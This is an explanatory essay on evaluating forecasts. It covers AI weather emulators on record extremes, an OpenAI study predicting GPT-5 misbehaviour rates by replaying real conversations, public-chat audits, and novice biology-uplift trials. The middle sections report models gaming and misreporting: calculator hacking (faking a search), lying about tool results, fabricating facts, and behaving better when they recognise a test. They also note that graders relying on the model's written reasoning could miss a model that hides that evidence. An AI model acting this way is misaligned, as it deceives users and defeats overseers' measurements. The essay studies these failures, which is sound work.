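Zhang and colleagues added two checks for this problem. They compared errors only where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better, though on far fewer cases. These cases leave out every record that GraphCast missed and every false alarm that only HRES raised. The team also drew precision-recall curves, which show each model's precision at every share of records caught. HRES had better curves, which is stronger evidence because the curves count its false alarms against it. However, the main curves compare each model with its own reference dataset, and the two datasets contain different records.

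### Scores that count false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES and three emulators on the same records from 2022, using one reference dataset for all four. Zhang also led the records study. Aurora, a Microsoft emulator, was generally the best of the three emulators on scores that penalise false alarms.

| Records | Model | Miss rate | Precision | Records forecast per record observed |
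|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 35% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 71% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 54% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 38% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 64% | 0.15 |

HRES misses fewer records and Aurora raises fewer false alarms, so their ranking depends on how serious each type of error is. HRES had the smallest error on record days alone, but it did considerably worse than all three emulators on the threshold-weighted squared error at longer lead times.

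The threshold-weighted score ignores every day on which both the forecast and the outcome stay below the old record, t. For a forecast x and an outcome y, it charges

- (x − y)² if both exceed t,
- (y − t)² for a miss,
- (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) for a false alarm.

A forecast two degrees above the record gets a penalty of 12 if the outcome is two degrees below it, while the reverse mistake gets a penalty of 4. The score does not reward over-warning, but it can favor a forecaster who never warns. In the town example, the careful forecaster's warnings come true half the time, so the average outcome on warned days is 36°C, below the record. Because the score is designed for forecasts of the average, it treats those warnings as mistakes and puts the forecaster who never warns in first place.

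Asking for probabilities avoids this. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. If the careful forecaster gives 50% on the 14 warned days and 0% otherwise, the total is 6.5, the best in the table. The Brier score is proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

To judge how extreme the forecast is as well, researchers use the threshold-weighted CRPS (continuous ranked probability score). It adds up the Brier score for every possible temperature above t:

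twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed temperature y was at most z and 0 otherwise. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this tail-weighted score ranked the biased forecaster last, at 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the best-informed one. But a forecaster who ignored all current information scored 0.019, so a tail-weighted score may need a lot of data to separate good forecasters from uninformed ones. In some of their tests, unweighted scores detected real differences better.

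Biegert and colleagues also recalibrated the forecasts by replacing each one with the range of outcomes that had followed similar forecasts. This removed most of the differences between the models. If a smooth emulator regularly forecasts 36°C before 42°C days, a forecaster can learn to issue a warning at 36°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same approach and found that emulators gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The method fits the correction to the same data it scores, so it measures how useful a forecast could be after correction. The raw forecast is less useful.

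### Ensembles and record heat

Many weather services forecast probabilities by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics ensemble on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles had 64 and 56 members and the physics ensemble had 50, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. The average of each AI ensemble was off by 1.4 to 2.9 K on the records, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 K for the physics ensemble.

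That last comparison scores only record cases, so on its own it has the flaw described above, but the Brier score supports the same conclusion. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics ensemble on heat records, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also well calibrated, with 0.97 records observed for each one it forecast. The physics ensemble underforecast records, with 1.48 observed for each one it forecast.

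A simple statistical correction to the physics ensemble reduced the share of records that exceeded every member to 9 to 16%, as low as for the AI ensembles. But this miss rate alone does not show that the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, or that its Brier score improved by only 14%.

Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared two different kinds of forecast, an estimated average from the emulators and one simulated future from HRES. This is a good reason not to read too much into the emulators' missing records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. In the example with a one in four chance of 42°C, the smooth forecast of 33°C has a squared error of 81 when the record comes. A single simulated future would be right a quarter of the time and have an average squared error of 108. If both models had the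 same information, HRES should therefore have done worse even on record days. HRES forecast too many heat records, which can account for its advantage on heat, but it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records. It may have had better information about those, or the reference data may have favoured it because they come from the same physics model.

The results of the ensemble study depended heavily on the choice of reference. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather, ERA5 and the European Centre's operational analysis. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and at some lead times the physics ensemble predicted records better. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did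 better, by 7 to 19% on the Brier score for records. This is the most convincing of the three comparisons because no model learned directly from the station data, though it covers only one variable in one year.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Records like these are unprecedented for one place and month, but an emulator may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a harder case by removing strong storms from the training data of the emulator FourCastNet. They took out every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with the same amount removed at random. They trained each version five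 times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones.

All versions forecast ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about equally well. But the version that had never trained on strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. It also predicted that storms already strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. Tests on ordinary weather would not have exposed these failures.

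Removing the strong storms from only one ocean basin hurt the emulator's forecasts less, so it could apply some of what it had learned in one region to another. Strong storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure but form differently, did not help it forecast tropical ones. Sun and colleagues tested one emulator and one kind of event, but they expect the result to hold for other emulators trained in similar ways.

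Newer models still have trouble with intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one AI ensemble predicted cyclone positions better than the European physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. Training on cyclone records seems to help. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to an AI model's training data, and the model's intensity forecasts beat those of a specialised physics model. The records include only storms that have occurred, so this result doesn't show that the model can forecast storms stronger than any on record.

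### What carries over to graders

The forecaster's dilemma also applies to graders. In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that missed almost no faults also flagged almost every run. A grader that reports a probability of harm has an advantage over one that gives only a verdict, because its probabilities can be evaluated with a proper scoring rule.

A team that trains its own judge can also copy the cyclone experiment. It can train one judge without any examples of one type of failure, train another with the same number of examples removed at random, and compare how well the two judges catch that type.

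Even a biased emulator can help decide where to spend computation. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an emulator to identify which runs of a physics simulation were heading towards a heatwave, then duplicated those runs and stopped less promising ones. The emulator's own estimates of how often heatwaves occur were wrong even for events expected once in a few decades. When the emulator was used only to select runs, 400 physics runs gave accurate estimates for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, with up to about 100 times less computation than usual. These estimates came from counting heatwaves in the physics runs and correcting for the duplication. Stratified sampling by a grader's verdict similarly uses the grader to choose which cases to check and the reference evaluation to produce the estimate.

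Recalibration and calibration checks are much harder to copy for graders because they need many failures. If a grader's probabilities imply ten harmful outputs in a sample of 10,000 and experts find exactly ten, the true ratio of observed to forecast failures could be from about 0.5 to 1.8. That range includes both WeatherNext 2's 0.97 and the physics ensemble's 1.48. A grader's developer also has to pay for each label, including labels for outputs the grader passed, whereas weather stations record the temperature whether or not anyone forecast a record.

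The weather also doesn't change in response to forecasts, whereas attackers can look for a grader's errors and training can push a model toward them, making the grader's measured miss rate out of date.

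## Pre-release predictions compared with what happened

An AI developer can test its predictions by writing down, before a release, how often it expects a new model to misbehave, and then counting how often the model does so once people are using it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

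Safety testers usually write their prompts or pick difficult ones. Deployment simulation starts from ordinary conversations instead:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
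4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour and grade the replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to the model's real replies and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. An LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the last reply in each conversation for 11 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and 9 categories of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from 2 to 322 flagged replies per 100,000, and only five categories exceeded the example pool's rate of 100 per 100,000.

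Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation was r = 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7.

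Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A naive forecast that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2, has a correlation of 0.87 with the published rates, compared with 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. So most of the correlation reflects what OpenAI already knew from the previous model.

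The forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by more than a factor of two in five of the 20 categories, and it was too low in all five.

A harder test is whether the simulation predicts which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, in cases where the real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. On the disallowed content that both methods cover, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

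Three of the baseline's six errors were on extremism. No model had ever failed a Challenging Prompt on extremism, so the score was zero before and after each release, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation still looks better, but ten cases are too few to be convincing. The ties do show a limit of Challenging Prompts, because a test on which every model scores zero can't detect a change. Extremism was also rare enough in real use (about 0.1 to 5 flagged replies per 100,000) that a change could easily go unnoticed.

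### What the registered tests found

Researchers who can choose their analysis after seeing the results may, without meaning to, choose one that flatters their method. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance for GPT-5.4. Two of them were that the simulation would beat the naive forecast and that it would beat one based on Challenging Prompts. They scored each forecast by

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

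where p is the predicted rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

A sign-flip test checks whether the simulation's lower average loss could be luck. If neither method is better, the difference between them in each category was equally likely to favor either one. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs. In 24 of them, the simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the observed one, which gives p = 0.047.

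The published p-values changed considerably during the study.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after improvements to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team improved the simulation and froze new forecasts in April, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates yet, so the April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method. But only the March forecasts were available for the release decision, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

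The last row includes corrections for two mistakes that the team found after seeing the real rates. A programming error had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it should. A copying error had made the naive forecast look worse by giving GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 is not confirmatory, and it is also a marginal result on nine categories.

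The simulation had a lower loss than the naive forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but a higher average loss, because the score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. It predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 322, which was too low by a factor of about 2.5. For extremism, it predicted 1.3 when the real rate was 4.6, a factor of 3.5. The error on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much loss as the error on extremism. This weighting is reasonable if every flagged reply matters equally, but it means the test mostly measures how well the method predicts the most common categories.

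The simulation beat the naive forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than it did from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation could come from changes to ChatGPT's instructions, which no simulation run before the release could have predicted.

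### The worst forecast

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

An error like this can come from the conversations, because people may use a new model differently from the old one, or from the environment, because the simulated model may not run under the same conditions as the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these sources by having GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations:

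- Replayed on its own conversations, GPT-5.4 should misbehave as often as it did in reality. Any difference comes from the environment.
- Comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations keeps the environment fixed. Any difference comes from the mix of conversations.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies in the simulation and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so a forecast can be close to the truth even when both are large.

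That is fairly encouraging, since it is easier to fix software than to predict people's habits. A developer can also look for environment errors before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. But calculator hacking involves a tool, and tools are hard to simulate. Suppose a coding agent deleted a file, queried a server and read the response in the original conversation. The server may have changed since then, and giving an untested model access to the live server could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

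Williams and colleagues had another LLM imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then gave a GPT-5.4-based detector a real and a simulated ending of the same session and had it identify the real one. With a basic imitation, the detector picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the imitating LLM could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The detector's failure to tell the endings apart is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be, and the study does not compare its predictions for GPT-5.5's coding sessions with what happened after the model's release.

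### One grader on both sides

The same LLM judge graded the simulated and real replies, so the study tests how well the simulated conversations stand in for real use, but not how accurate the judge is. If the judge flags only a tenth of the harmful replies in some category, it will do so both before and after the release, so the forecast and the outcome can agree perfectly while both are ten times too low.

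False alarms can also make a poor forecast look good. Suppose a category's true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the simulation produces only 1 per 100,000, a tenfold error. If the judge catches every true case but also wrongly flags 20 acceptable replies per 100,000, both in the simulation and after release, the measured rates are about 21 and 30. The forecast then seems to be off by a factor of only 1.4. A false alarm rate of 20 per 100,000 (0.02%) would be excellent for any grader described so far, yet half of the 20 categories had measured rates below that.

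Williams and colleagues reused grading prompts that OpenAI had already validated, and they describe their figures as rates according to those prompts. Several misalignment categories depend on what the model writes in its private reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model had the right information or knew the claim was false. If a future model left this evidence out of its reasoning, both the predicted and observed rates would fall, and the forecast would still look accurate.

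To check the judge, experts would have to label samples of both the simulated and the real replies, including replies that the judge passed. This checking is difficult when failures are rare.

### Failures that never come up

The simulation can only find failures that happen in the conversations it replays. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

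1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the rule of three implies that a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30 million conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, so if each had one conversation a week, such a failure would happen about 80 times a week. OpenAI says the method isn't suitable for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

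The team's third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT at a rate above about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. They chose that threshold because any kind of misalignment above it would almost certainly appear at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and they assumed that the audit would then find it. The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the evidence for the assumption is one retrospective success, in which the audit picked out calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common and easy to describe, and the audit might miss a subtler fault even if it appeared ten times.

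Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for it. But they note that this won't help if the failures come from a new ability that nobody could have used in the old conversations.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Improving the grader doesn't remove this error, because the replies themselves are different. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, the measured rate will be one in 100,000.

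Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

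A model may recognise a test when asked but not consider the possibility unprompted, so the team also searched the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly raised the possibility of being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, and in 1.2 to 27% of runs on two groups of alignment tests. It discussed how somebody might be overseeing or grading the model in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62 to 76% of runs on those tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

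These figures are good evidence that replayed conversations look real to the model, but they don't measure how much recognising a test changes its behaviour. The monitors judged that thoughts about being tested influenced decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated use, but this is another model's judgment of written reasoning. Measuring the effect directly would require the same situations in two forms, one that the model recognises as a test and one that it doesn't, which is difficult for situations that are rare in ordinary use.

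### Public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

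Predictions from WildChat were surprisingly accurate considering the age of the data. In most categories, the average error was within a factor of three. Across the three releases Williams and colleagues studied, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's WildChat replies at about the same rate as in real use. But 5% of predictions were off by more than a factor of about 11. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would misbehave more in a category were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

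The predictions were much worse for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so a few extreme cases or a different kind of average may explain it. Their scoring rule for rare events also showed a significant gap, so the direction is not in doubt. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few opportunities to lie about its tools.

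### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag replies as misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool. Petri instead generates long conversations intended to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception, sabotage of oversight or self-preservation.

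The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency, so that models which behave well in everyday use also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, even though its scenarios are meant to draw out rarer, more serious ones. In that case, both methods would be measuring general quality, and we could learn little about serious failures from their agreement. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

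If a serious failure happens once in 100,000 replies, a WildChat run of 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including even one. Common faults therefore decide the WildChat ranking, and Petri, whatever it measures, ranked these models in nearly the same order. A correlation that high could still arise if developers had reduced common faults and rare, serious ones together. Newer models did better on both measures, and any two measures that improve steadily over time will rank models similarly.

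Telling the explanations apart would require splitting Petri's scores by severity and checking whether the models rank in the same order on the worst behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Written biology tests and a laboratory trial

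Developers also want to predict what people could do with a model's help. One of their main worries is that a chatbot could enable an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. Nobody can observe that safely, so for years the evidence came mainly from written tests.

The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why laboratory procedures go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22% on average, and recent models answering alone scored 55 to 61%. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without access to LLMs on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The novices with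 LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

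| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The main result, in the first row, shows no sign of a benefit. The last row is significant by the usual standard, but it is one of several comparisons and excludes dropouts, which can upset the balance that random assignment creates.

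Other results also suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. The LLM group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the LLM group reached the step. The steps are not independent, though, since somebody who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

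### How much the trial could have detected

The trial had too few successes to be informative about its main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that size. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

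As with a grader's miss rate, the precision depended almost entirely on the nine people out of 153 who succeeded. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial rules out some of what people had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the results from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without LLMs and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

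The forecast success rate of 27% with LLMs was far too high, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%. But the forecast that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (from 12% to 27%) is within the trial's interval for that ratio. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, but it is less certain that they were wrong about how much LLMs help.

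### Why the tests and the laboratory disagreed

A common reading of the trial was that people who can get the right answer from a model on a written test may still fail in the laboratory because they are clumsy or don't know the equipment. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which fits the idea that beginners needed to watch somebody do the work.

Another explanation is that beginners could not get good answers out of the models. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The written-test study by Zhang supports this explanation, because LLMs working alone often beat the novices they were helping. On the virology test, assisted novices scored 28%, about half the score of the latest models alone. In the laboratory, 40% of the LLM group never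 uploaded a photograph of their work, though neither photographs nor heavier use predicted success at growing cells.

The models were also wrong more often than the first analysis of the trial suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, a purely computational step that an LLM should be able to help with. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 77 people in the LLM group as choosing correctly because the materials they requested included the right pieces. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded.

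This changes the estimated difficulty of the bench work, raising the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. They add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial's main result doesn't depend on the recoding, since trial staff measured the finished samples. But an error in an intermediate measurement had supported the wrong explanation of that result, which in turn supported too much confidence that the result would hold for better models.

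Computer-based tests can also be too pessimistic. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. All three physical runs worked, a better result than the model got in the robot maker's simulator. The researchers think this is because they kept showing the model its error messages in the physical test until the instructions ran, while in the simulated test the model often didn't check its own work thoroughly. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, so this is only weak evidence that the simulated scores were too low.

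### A result that dates quickly

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR estimates that LAB-Bench, a well-known written benchmark, cost even more, at $2.9 million, but a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the written tests, which developers can apply to every model in between. The written tests would then be the proxy and the trials the reference evaluation, but both the models and people's skill at using them would change between trials.

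There is still little evidence on newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Reflection's model Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. An expert scored the written plans, but nobody carried them out. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, while the others together scored about 10. A comparison of group averages would depend mostly on which group that person happened to join. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

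After learning the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected about 7% of the LLM group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. A repeat of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, which METR suggests would change how people think about the risk. If better models only doubled a beginner's chance of success, from 6.6% to 13%, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the gain.
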